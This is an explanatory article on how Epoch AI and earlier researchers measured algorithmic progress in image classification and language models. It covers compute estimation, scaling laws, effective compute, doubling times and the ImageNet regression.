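# Epoch AI's estimates of algorithmic progress in image classification and language models

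## What algorithmic progress is and why people tried to measure it

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to train an AI model to a given level of performance. Two studies from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated its rate. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated that better methods had halved the computation needed by programs that classify photographs about every nine months since 2012, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated a halving about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 for programs that predict text, with an interval of about 5 to 14 months. Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, corresponds to a doubling about every two years.

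AI models improved enormously over this decade, but their developers also used far more computation to train each one. Both studies estimated how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs and how much came from better methods. The two contributed about equally in image classification, while bigger runs mattered more in language models. The split matters in practice because a bigger run takes more chips, electricity and money, whereas a better method lets developers do more with the chips they already have. It is also relevant to the debate about AI systems that speed up AI research.

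Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu wrote the first paper at Epoch AI, then called Epoch. Besiroglu also belonged to MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Besiroglu and Anson Ho shared first authorship of the second paper, which they wrote with seven colleagues from Epoch, MIT and Northeastern University.

"Algorithm" has a loose meaning in this work. Ho, in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), counts new network architectures, new optimizers (the procedures that adjust a network during training) and other changes, from small adjustments to rare major advances such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include the effects of better data too. Ho and colleagues could not tell whether a model needed less text because its method was better or because the text was cleaner,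 so some later authors prefer the name "software progress". The language study covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later gains from fine-tuning or prompting.

### Training compute

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, in the whole training run. Many developers never publish this total. In *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch AI asked them to do so, partly because outsiders cannot otherwise separate the effect of scale from that of new algorithms.

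Where the figure is missing, analysts estimate it in one of two ways. The first, described in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, is to count the operations. An analyst works out from the network's design how many operations it performs on one example (the forward pass) and multiplies by three, because the backward pass, which computes how to correct the parameters, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The analyst then multiplies the result by the number of examples and by the number of times the network goes through them. For the original transformer of 2017, a forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token (a word or a fragment of one). The developers ran 300,000 training steps on 25,000 tokens each, which gives a total of about 7 × 10^18 FLOP.

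The other way to estimate training compute is from the hardware, by multiplying the training time, the number of chips, the peak speed of a chip and a utilisation rate. Chips run well below their peak speed because they have to wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the organisation's current database, gives 30–50% utilisation as typical for large runs. Its example is ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose developers reported that training took the equivalent of one Nvidia chip running for roughly 2,500 days. At a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

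These reconstructions are rough. Epoch AI now gives a margin of error of a factor of three for its most confident entries, ten for its moderately confident ones and about thirty for its speculative ones. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every nine months, a threefold error in one model's compute is equivalent to more than a year of progress.

### Accuracy, loss and perplexity

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and the version relevant here has 1.28 million training images in a thousand categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which a model's first guess is the right label. AlexNet, the 2012 network that drew the field towards deep learning, reached about 63% after 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP of training. By 2021 the best networks trained without extra data reached about 87%.

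Researchers measure language models differently, by loss or perplexity. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, and researchers average this over a long text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in twenty would have a loss of about 3.0. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. Here it is 20, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures. A small difference in loss can correspond to a large one in perplexity, since a fall of 0.7 in loss cuts perplexity by about half.

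### The scaling law and effective compute

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from the resources that went into it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and proposed this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and its data grow.

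The five constants come from fitting the formula to the results of training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed that the fitting procedure behind the original values had stopped too early. They obtained E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658 from 240 data points read off a published graph. Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens would lower that only to about 1.94.

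Size and data together fix the compute. For a transformer, training compute C is close to

C ≈ 6ND

The six is the number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass uses two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass uses four more. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the rule against a detailed count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than about 10%. For Chinchilla, the rule gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

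Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since a reference year. Suppose a new method brought a model with Chinchilla's size and data down to a loss of 1.94, and the old method needs twice the parameters and twice the tokens, and so four times the compute, to reach the same loss. The new run then has an effective compute of about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, although the chips performed only a quarter of those operations. The doubling time is how long algorithmic progress alone takes to double effective compute, which is also how long it takes to halve the compute needed to reach a given performance. If effective compute doubles every eight months, a fourfold increase takes sixteen months.

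### Evidence from older fields of computing

Attempts to separate software gains from hardware gains predate the studies of neural networks. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) gathered records on logic puzzles, game playing, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace did the work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wanted to know how fast an AI system might improve. Grace concluded that the gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware.

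The records behind that range are uneven. Chess programs gained about fifty rating points a year over four decades, and hardware accounted for around half of that, according to noisy estimates. The largest number factored grew by some 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but computing power rose ten-thousand-fold in the same period, and Grace could not say how much of the growth it explained. Grace also warned that fast-moving problems attract benchmarks and reports, so the figures are probably optimistic. Nearly all of them measure how much better the programs became, and there is little data on how much research that took.

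A cleaner test changes either the hardware or the software, but not both. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran such tests in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They studied linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints, and its harder mixed-integer form, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. An old solver ran about 20 times faster on a modern processor than on a machine of its own era. On the modern processor, the best solvers of 2020 were about nine times faster than the best of about 2001 on linear problems and about fifty times faster on mixed-integer ones.

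Those averages leave out the hardest cases. In one benchmark set, no old solver could solve 149 of the problems within 24 hours, while the new solvers could solve many of them within seconds. The speed-up on such problems has no definite value. As Koch and colleagues point out, a researcher could get any speed-up factor by adding more problems that the old programs cannot solve and raising the time limit.

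Even without this complication, the choice of problems and period matters a great deal. A fiftyfold gain in two decades is a doubling about every three and a half years, and a ninefold gain is a doubling about every six. Yet Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, reported a doubling every 13 months over 21 years for commercial solvers on a set of mixed-integer problems, with hardware held fixed.

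Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared twenty years of progress in software and hardware. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false can satisfy a logical formula. They ran three modern solvers on a computer from 1999 and three solvers from 1996–2003 on a computer from 2019. Each solver got the same 200 problems, with fifteen minutes for each. The new solvers on the old computer solved between 77 and 106 problems, and the old solvers on the new computer solved between 71 and 93. On this benchmark, twenty years of software progress helped at least as much as twenty years of hardware progress. The new solvers on the new computer solved 188 to 195.

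Solvers may have improved faster than most algorithms. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to find out what is typical. (Neil Thompson later co-wrote the language-model paper.) They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to assemble 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list. Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all. But 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone had found an algorithm whose number of steps no longer grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

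For the rest, the answer depended on the size of the problem. With a thousand data items, 18% of families had improved faster than hardware; with a million items it was 30%, and with a billion 43%. If one method takes n steps and a better one takes a number proportional to the logarithm of n, the better method's advantage widens as n grows. So a single "rate of algorithmic progress" can be ill-defined unless the scale is specified, and the same difficulty arises with neural networks.

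### Why machine learning needed another method

Sherry and Thompson could work from step counts because they studied only exact algorithms, which are guaranteed to find the correct or optimal answer. For these algorithms, computer scientists can derive how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. Erdil and Besiroglu explain that they took a statistical approach because no theorem gives the number of training steps a neural network needs to reach, say, 80% accuracy on ImageNet.

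The time-leap test does not transfer easily either. Running a 2012 network on a 2022 chip shows only the effect of better hardware. To learn how much compute the old method would need to match a new one, a researcher would have to scale it up far beyond anything its designers tried, and it might never match the new one. Hernandez and Brown avoided this problem by setting a low target, AlexNet's accuracy, and measuring how little compute later networks needed to reach it.

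The Epoch researchers used a scaling law in place of a theorem. They collected published results from many models and fitted a formula in which performance depends on the resources used to build a model and on its publication date. If later models do better than earlier ones with the same resources, the fit attributes the difference to algorithms, and the scaling law converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. The method needs no new training runs, which makes it affordable to study a decade of models. But the publication date represents every change in method at once, so the fit can't show which inventions produced the gain.

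## The compute-equivalent gain and the fixed-threshold method

The compute-equivalent gain of a better training method is the factor by which training compute would have to grow for the old method to do equally well. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for single improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gave it a more general definition.

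A training method here means everything about training except the amount of compute, including the balance between parameters and data. If a new method trained with C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as an old method trained with C FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain at that scale is f(C). For example, if the old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs only 10^19, then f(10^20) is 10.

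The gain is a function because the saving may vary with scale. A single number is enough only if f has the same value g at every scale. In that case, A′ with C FLOP always performs like A with g × C FLOP. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, the curve for A′ is the curve for A shifted sideways by log g. Effective compute depends on this condition because it multiplies a run's compute by the same efficiency factor at every scale.

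A simplified scaling law shows when the condition holds. Suppose the loss above its irreducible minimum is k/C^s, where C is compute, k sets the level of the curve and s sets how steeply it falls. If a new method lowers k to k′ and leaves s unchanged, the gain is (k/k′)^(1/s) at every scale. When s is small, a small improvement in loss can therefore be equivalent to a large increase in compute. With s = 0.1, close to the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small modern transformers, a 10% cut in k is equivalent to multiplying compute by (1/0.9)^10, or about 2.9.

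If the new method also changes s, no sideways shift turns one curve into the other. For example, raising s from 0.08 to 0.10 makes f grow in proportion to C^0.2, so the gain becomes ten times larger each time compute grows 100,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues report evidence that the move to transformers had this kind of effect. The gain is also undefined if the old method levels off below the new method's performance, because no amount of compute would then let the old method match it.

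### Doubling times and yearly factors

Some authors report algorithmic progress as a doubling time and others as a factor per year. If the doubling time is T months, a year contains 12/T doublings, so the yearly factor is 2^(12/T). A doubling time of 16 months gives a yearly factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.68. For the reverse conversion, T = 12 × log 2 / log(yearly factor), so a threefold gain each year means a doubling about every 7.6 months.

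| Doubling time | Gain in one year | Compute still needed after one year | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 1.41× | 71% | 32× |
| 16 months | 1.68× | 59% | 181× |
| 9 months | 2.52× | 40% | 10,300× |
| 8 months | 2.83× | 35% | 32,800× |

A yearly gain of 1.68 means that effective compute grows by 68% a year, while the compute needed falls by 41%, to 1/1.68 of its earlier level. Over a decade, halving the doubling time from 16 months to 8 months squares the total gain, as the last column shows.

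### The ImageNet measurement of 2020

Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI made the first measurement of this kind for neural networks, using AlexNet's accuracy as the fixed target. They counted operations because dollar costs depend on more than the algorithm. In the DAWNBench competition, entrants cut the cost of training a network to a set ImageNet accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, but part of that drop came from faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and better use of the hardware.

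Hernandez and Brown set the target at AlexNet's level of 79.1% top-5 accuracy. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images for which the right label is among a model's five best guesses. They trained fifteen well-known networks from open-source code, mostly with the suggested settings, and noted the epoch, or pass through the training images, in which each network first reached the target. The creators of a sixteenth network, EfficientNet-b0, supplied its figures.

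AlexNet uses 0.77 billion operations per image and trained for 90 epochs, for a total of 69 billion operations per training image. EfficientNet-b0 uses 0.39 billion and needed four epochs, for a total of 1.6 billion. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about five and a half times in seven years. Hernandez and Brown give the doubling time as 16 months. Moore's law would have produced an 11-fold gain over the same period.

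| Network | Year | Epochs to match AlexNet | Operations per image (billions) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

GoogLeNet saved compute by learning in far fewer epochs than AlexNet, although it used more than twice as many operations per image. ShuffleNet needed more epochs than GoogLeNet but used very few operations per image. VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but took about 40% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. VGG-11's result does not affect the trend, which follows only the network that needed the least compute at each date.

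The measured gain depended heavily on details of the training. At first, many networks reached the target in exactly the 31st epoch, when the schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) to a tenth. Hernandez and Brown then lowered the rate gradually for every network except AlexNet, and this often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold. If AlexNet's training had ended at epoch 62, by which point it had reached 78.8% accuracy, the overall gain would have been 30 instead of 44.

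Part of the gain also came from choosing a suitable size. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, is larger than it needs to be to match AlexNet's accuracy, and when Hernandez and Brown scaled it down, it needed 2.1 times less compute to do so. But AlexNet was the only network that its designers had tuned for this accuracy, so the later ones might have reached it sooner with settings chosen for that target.

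The few comparisons possible on other tasks suggested faster progress. In English-to-French translation, the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every six months. In the board game Go, AlphaZero matched its predecessor from about a year earlier with eight times less compute. But each figure is based on just two systems, and both Go programs came from one research group.

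Hernandez and Brown also used their result to estimate growth in effective compute. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and ShuffleNet v2 had brought a 25-fold gain by 2018, so they multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase. They describe this estimate as more speculative than the rest of the paper. It applies a gain measured at AlexNet's small scale to the largest runs of 2018, which is valid only if the gain is the same at both scales.

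### How the threshold affects the rate

The estimated rate can depend on the target accuracy, and AlexNet's is only one possible target. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how fast compute requirements fell for five levels of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. The yearly factors in the last column follow from their halving times.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time | Gain in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× |
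| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

An old network can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, so a better method saves only a moderate amount. Close to the best accuracy on record, extra compute barely improves the old network. It would need an enormous amount to reach the target, if it could reach it at all, so even a slight improvement in method counts as a huge saving. The last row reflects these diminishing returns more than the speed of research.

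The threshold matters much less below the top of the range. The halving time shortens by only a month as the threshold rises from 60% to 80% accuracy. Hernandez and Brown had made a rough check using ResNet-50's accuracy as the target and found a doubling every 17 months instead of 16.

Erdil and Besiroglu later used a regression with no fixed threshold and obtained a halving time of nine months, compared with the earlier estimate of 16 months. They name AlexNet's low accuracy as one reason for the gap. Judging by their own table, it can explain only a small part, since the halving time is under eight months even at 60% accuracy.

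Their other explanation is that old networks rebuilt with modern software may benefit from later improvements, which would make the old methods look better than they were. Most of their examples are libraries that make chips run faster. These shorten a training run but should have little effect on the number of operations it takes. A more relevant case comes from Hernandez and Brown, who believe their version of AlexNet started from better initial parameters than the original. That would lower the measured gain, though nobody has shown by how much.

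Fixed thresholds also leave few models to compare. In an extreme case from an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, the language model GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival, Grok 4, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, in a year. The essay treats such results as outliers and uses the median over many thresholds, but it still describes the method as noisy in general.

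The estimated pace of progress also depends on the measure of performance. As Ho points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, the perplexity of language models has fallen fairly steadily. But the amount of text a model can take in at once grew slowly until around 2022, then rose sharply after the introduction of FlashAttention, a more efficient way to run part of the transformer.

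### Two directions of comparison

Even with the task and the measure settled, there are two ways to compare an old method with a new one. In Ho's example, one can calculate how much more compute the 2020 methods would need to match the performance of 2024, or how much less the 2024 methods need to match the performance of 2020. Ho notes that people often conflate the two.

The answers are equal if f is constant, but otherwise they can differ widely. In the earlier example, f grows in proportion to C^0.2. If the new method needs 10^19 FLOP to match an old run of 10^20, the saving is tenfold. But if the new method is trained with the full 10^20 FLOP, the old method would need about 1.8 × 10^21 to match it, which is 18 times as much. If the saving were a thousandfold, the second comparison would give about 5,600. The disagreement grows with the distance between the methods, which fits Ho's remark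 that it matters most for years that are far apart.

Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute the new methods need. This is the easier experiment, but some new methods work well only at large scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who trained a miniature vision transformer with the compute of an image-recognition network from 1989. The transformer performed poorly. A comparison at that scale would show little or no gain from the transformer, although transformers now do very well with more compute.

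The opposite comparison usually requires extrapolation. Hernandez and Brown suggest that DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play video games, might have needed at least a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo to reach AlphaGo's level at Go. They use this example to argue that their 44-fold figure may greatly understate progress in image classification. The first system with a new ability may already be a large advance over earlier systems, and a measurement that starts with AlexNet leaves out AlexNet's own advance.

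### Improvements made after pretraining

Davidson and colleagues asked how much more compute the old method would need to match each single improvement that developers add after pretraining. Examples are teaching a model to use a search engine, prompting it to reason step by step, or having it write many solutions and choosing the best.

To define the gain, they measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, then add the improvement and measure again. They then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C. In the notation used above, this is f(C′), the gain at the larger of the two scales.

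They relied on published results rather than new experiments, looking for cases in which a small model with an improvement beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model of about 6.7 billion parameters trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had been trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests is more than 20. Toolformer's extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as its original training run. It showed no significant gain on translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system.

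Most of the surveyed improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. In a summary of the paper under the same title, Epoch AI puts the typical gain at 5 to 30 times on relevant benchmarks. The one-time cost of an improvement was always below 10% of the pretraining cost and often below 0.1%.

The individual estimates are much less reliable than the general picture. Prompting a model to reason step by step had an estimated compute-equivalent gain of about 9 on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, based on a comparison within Google's PaLM family. But the largest PaLM model had been trained on too little text for its size, so its extra compute improved performance less than it should have, which inflated the estimate. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with another family of models and mostly less mathematical tasks, seven of the eight results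 were between 1.2 and 2. The eighth was meaningless because the larger model had done worse than the smaller one.

A very high gain may therefore mean only that extra pretraining does little for the task. Google trained a version of PaLM further on scientific papers and had it choose its answers by majority vote. A fitted line put the gain at 1.2 million on hard mathematics problems. Davidson and colleagues consider some of the figures from this fit implausible. They also warn that researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their own technique looks best.

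At a doubling every eight months, a gain of 5 to 30 would equal between 19 and 39 months of progress in pretraining. This comparison gives only a sense of size, because a yearly rate describes how the whole field's methods improve over time, while Davidson's figures describe single steps, each on the tasks where it helps. Training a model to use a calculator, for example, improves its arithmetic, whereas more pretraining improves almost everything. Davidson's figures also do not show how often such steps occur.

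Researchers also can't simply multiply the gains from individual improvements to get a total. Davidson and colleagues suspect that several improvements aimed at the same task together yield much less than the product of their separate gains, but they had too little data to test this. They propose tracking the gain from the best available improvements each year, which would give a rate that researchers could compare with the one for pretraining.

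Such a rate would still omit any extra computation needed to run the model. In one of the surveyed techniques, a model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model picks the most promising. This allowed a model with 6 billion parameters to outperform one with 175 billion, which corresponds to a more than 26-fold gain in training compute. However, each answer took about 200 times as much computation as it would have without the technique.

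## The ImageNet regression

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to published ImageNet results. It predicts a network's top-1 accuracy from its training compute, the number of images in its training set and its year of publication. The terms for the year measure algorithmic progress.

### The data

The data extend a collection that Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) assembled for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. For ImageNet, they found 166 networks in 127 papers, but only 62 of the networks had usable computation figures. Erdil and Besiroglu report 124 networks, but it is unclear from their wording whether this counts the older collection or the extended one. They estimated training compute mostly by counting operations.

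Epoch's researchers took at most three of the best networks from each paper. They preferred published results to new experiments because some methods work well only at a certain scale, and researchers usually publish a network at a scale that suits it.

They left out re-implementations, in which researchers rebuild and retrain a network from an earlier paper. They found the accuracies reported for such networks unreliable, and a rebuilt network may benefit from software that did not exist when the original came out. ResNet-50, for example, is a 2015 design with an original accuracy of 75.3%. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) raised this to 79.3% with better training and small changes to the design, while the operations per image rose only from 3.9 to 4.3 billion. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) kept the original design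 and reached 80.4% with a more demanding training procedure. Dating either result to 2015 would attribute later methods to that year and so underestimate the progress since.

Erdil and Besiroglu also excluded networks from neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs automatically, because such networks probably scale differently from others. This rules out EfficientNet-b0, the network behind the 44-fold gain in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. But the exclusion can explain little of the gap between the two studies. Without EfficientNet-b0, the best network that Hernandez and Brown tested would be ShuffleNet v2, whose 25-fold gain by 2018 also amounts to a doubling every 15 or 16 months.

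Thompson and colleagues had already tried a simpler regression on 51 networks. They related the logarithm of the error rate to the logarithm of compute, then added the year. Adding the year raised the share of variance explained from 43% to 55%. They estimated that three years of progress was equivalent to ten times the compute, or a doubling about every 11 months. But they measured compute as the number of operations in one pass through the network, which ignores the length of training. If later networks trained for more epochs, part of this trend was due to extra compute.

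### The formula

The regression of Erdil and Besiroglu has one part for compute and one for data:

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

Here C is the effective compute budget and D the effective data budget, both on a logarithmic scale. The units are AlexNet's own training compute and number of images, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns each budget into a number between 0 and 1. The predicted accuracy P is the product of the two:

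P = σ(C) × σ(D)

Because the two terms multiply, neither resource can fully replace the other. If σ(D) is 0.86, no amount of compute will raise accuracy above 86%. The accuracies of real networks scatter around the prediction, and the regression treats this scatter as random noise in the log-odds of accuracy, ln(P/(1 − P)), which keeps every accuracy between 0 and 100%.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Estimate | Interval |
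|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | Starting level of the compute term | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| α_year | Yearly progress in using compute | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| α_compute | Effect of more compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| β₁ | Starting level of the data term | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| β_year | Yearly progress in using data | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
| β_data | Effect of more images | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

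For AlexNet, C is 0.889 and D is 1.783. The logistic function turns these into 0.709 and 0.856, and their product is the predicted accuracy, 61%, close to the 63% AlexNet reached. With the same compute and images but the methods of 2022, C would be 2.479 and D would be 1.973, and the predicted accuracy would be 81%. Using a thousand times AlexNet's compute with the methods of 2012 would raise the prediction to only 75%.

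The paper lists the size of the noise as −2.16. A standard deviation can't be negative, so this is presumably its natural logarithm. In that case the standard deviation is 0.115 in log-odds, or roughly two percentage points for a network with 80% accuracy.

The regression can separate the effect of the year from the effect of compute only because researchers trained networks with different amounts of compute in the same year.

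The formula also includes two assumptions about progress. First, the year and the logarithm of compute are added inside C, so a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale, as effective compute requires. Second, the yearly coefficients are constant from 2012 onwards. Erdil and Besiroglu held them constant because they had too few networks to estimate each year separately, and most of those were recent. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace of progress was actually constant.

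### The link to scaling laws

The product of two logistic terms looks unlike the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, but for accurate networks the two nearly coincide. When x is large, σ(x) is close to 1 − e^−x. Multiplying two such terms and dropping the tiny product e^−C × e^−D gives the error rate:

1 − P ≈ e^−C + e^−D = A(t)/compute^0.154 + B(t)/images^0.063

Here t is the number of years since 2012, A(t) is e^−(0.889 + 0.159t) and B(t) is e^−(1.783 + 0.019t). As in the language-model law, two parts of the error each shrink as a power of a different resource.

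The ImageNet regression differs in three ways. It uses compute instead of the number of parameters, because Erdil and Besiroglu got a better fit that way. A and B fall over time to represent algorithmic progress. The regression also has no constant for irreducible error, so predicted accuracy approaches 100% as compute and data grow without limit, even though some of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

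The approximation is poor for AlexNet, where it gives an accuracy of 42% instead of 61%. For a network with 2022 methods and a thousand times AlexNet's compute, it gives 83%, compared with 85% from the full formula.

### Why the fit needed prior distributions

About a hundred networks is a small sample for fitting a formula with six coefficients and a noise term, and the data coefficients were especially hard to estimate. More than half of the networks were trained on the same images, so their results contain no information about the effect of a larger training set. Erdil and Besiroglu first fitted the formula without constraints to both the real data and simulated data sets. In about 5% of the simulated data sets, the data coefficients took unrealistic values.

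They therefore gave each unknown a prior distribution, which describes how plausible its possible values are before anyone looks at the data. All the priors are normal distributions centred on zero. Their variance is 1 for α₁, β₁ and the logarithm of the noise, and 0.09 for the other four coefficients. (The paper's text describes the priors on α₁ and β₁ as the narrower ones, but its formula shows the opposite.)

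They then searched for the most probable values given the priors and the data. This is equivalent to a maximum-likelihood fit with a penalty that grows with the square of each coefficient. A coefficient can still become large, but only if the data support it strongly enough to outweigh the penalty.

Erdil and Besiroglu chose the variances by leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted the formula to all the networks but one, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for every network. They kept the variances that gave the best predictions on average.

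The priors probably had little influence on the estimated speed of progress. Their variance of 0.09 means a standard deviation of 0.3, which is wide compared with the estimates of α_year and α_compute (both about 0.15) and their standard errors (0.045). A simpler formula might have needed no priors, but Erdil and Besiroglu found it hard to construct a realistic one in which algorithms could still save both compute and data.

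### From the coefficients to a doubling time

One year of progress adds α_year to C, and doubling the compute adds α_compute × ln 2. The doubling time T, in years, is therefore the solution of:

α_year × T = α_compute × ln 2

T = ln 2 × α_compute / α_year

With the estimates of 0.154 and 0.159, T is 0.693 × 0.154/0.159, or 0.67 years. That is about 8.1 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu report a T of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. This is a mean over bootstrap samples. They repeatedly drew a new data set at random from the original networks, refitted the formula and recalculated T. The mean is higher than 8.1 months because α_year is in the denominator of T. Lowering α_year to 0.08, about half the estimate, would raise T by eight months to 16, while increasing it by the same amount would reduce T by less than three months, to 5.4. Samples with a low α_year therefore raise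 both the mean and the upper end of the interval. Expressed as yearly factors, the interval is 1.4 to 10.4.

The paper also expresses the pace as an expansion of the effective compute budget by 100.96% a year. This number is the ratio α_year/α_compute, which measures growth in the natural logarithm of compute. A rise of 1.0096 in the logarithm multiplies effective compute by e^1.0096, or about 2.7, each year, which means it doubles every 8.2 months. Reading 100.96% as an ordinary growth rate would instead give a doubling every 12 months, which contradicts the nine-month figure. The published coefficients give a ratio of 1.03, so the 100.96% may itself be an average over bootstrap samples.

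This rate is high partly because the exponent on compute is small. In the approximate scaling law, a year of progress lowers the compute part of the error by only about 15% (e^−0.159 is 0.853), but the same reduction through compute alone would take 2.8 times as much of it.

Later work generally uses the rounded figure of nine months. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for estimating how research effort turns into progress, lists that figure for computer vision and treats such doubling times as coarse averages over a large class of problems. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites the vision study among the sources on algorithmic efficiency.

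### Saving compute and saving data

A better algorithm can reach the same accuracy with fewer operations or with fewer images. In the regression, α_year measures the saving in compute and β_year measures the saving in data. Only α_year is clearly different from zero. The estimate of β_year is 0.019, but its interval includes negative values, so methods might have become worse at using data.

Dividing β_year by β_data converts this trend into growth of the data budget. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that growth at 37.64% a year, again on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.46. The interval runs from −46.95% to 134.46%. At the lower end, researchers would need 60% more images each year to get the same result, and at the upper end only about a quarter as many. The estimate is imprecise because so many networks share one training set. The networks that used more images were usually pretrained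 on a different, larger collection, which makes the comparison even harder.

Erdil and Besiroglu also used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order of adding the factors, to divide up the predicted improvement from one well-known network to another. They did this because growth in the two budgets is not enough to tell which kind of saving improved accuracy more, since the logistic curves flatten as the budgets grow. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, compute-saving algorithms account for 59.7% of the improvement and data-saving algorithms for 5.2%, an 11-fold difference. Between ResNeXt-101, a successor of ResNet, and ViT-e, a very large vision transformer, the shares are 24.2% and 6.1%, a fourfold difference. The other nine pairs lie in between. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, their summary of the paper, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) conclude that more than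 75% of algorithmic progress saved compute.

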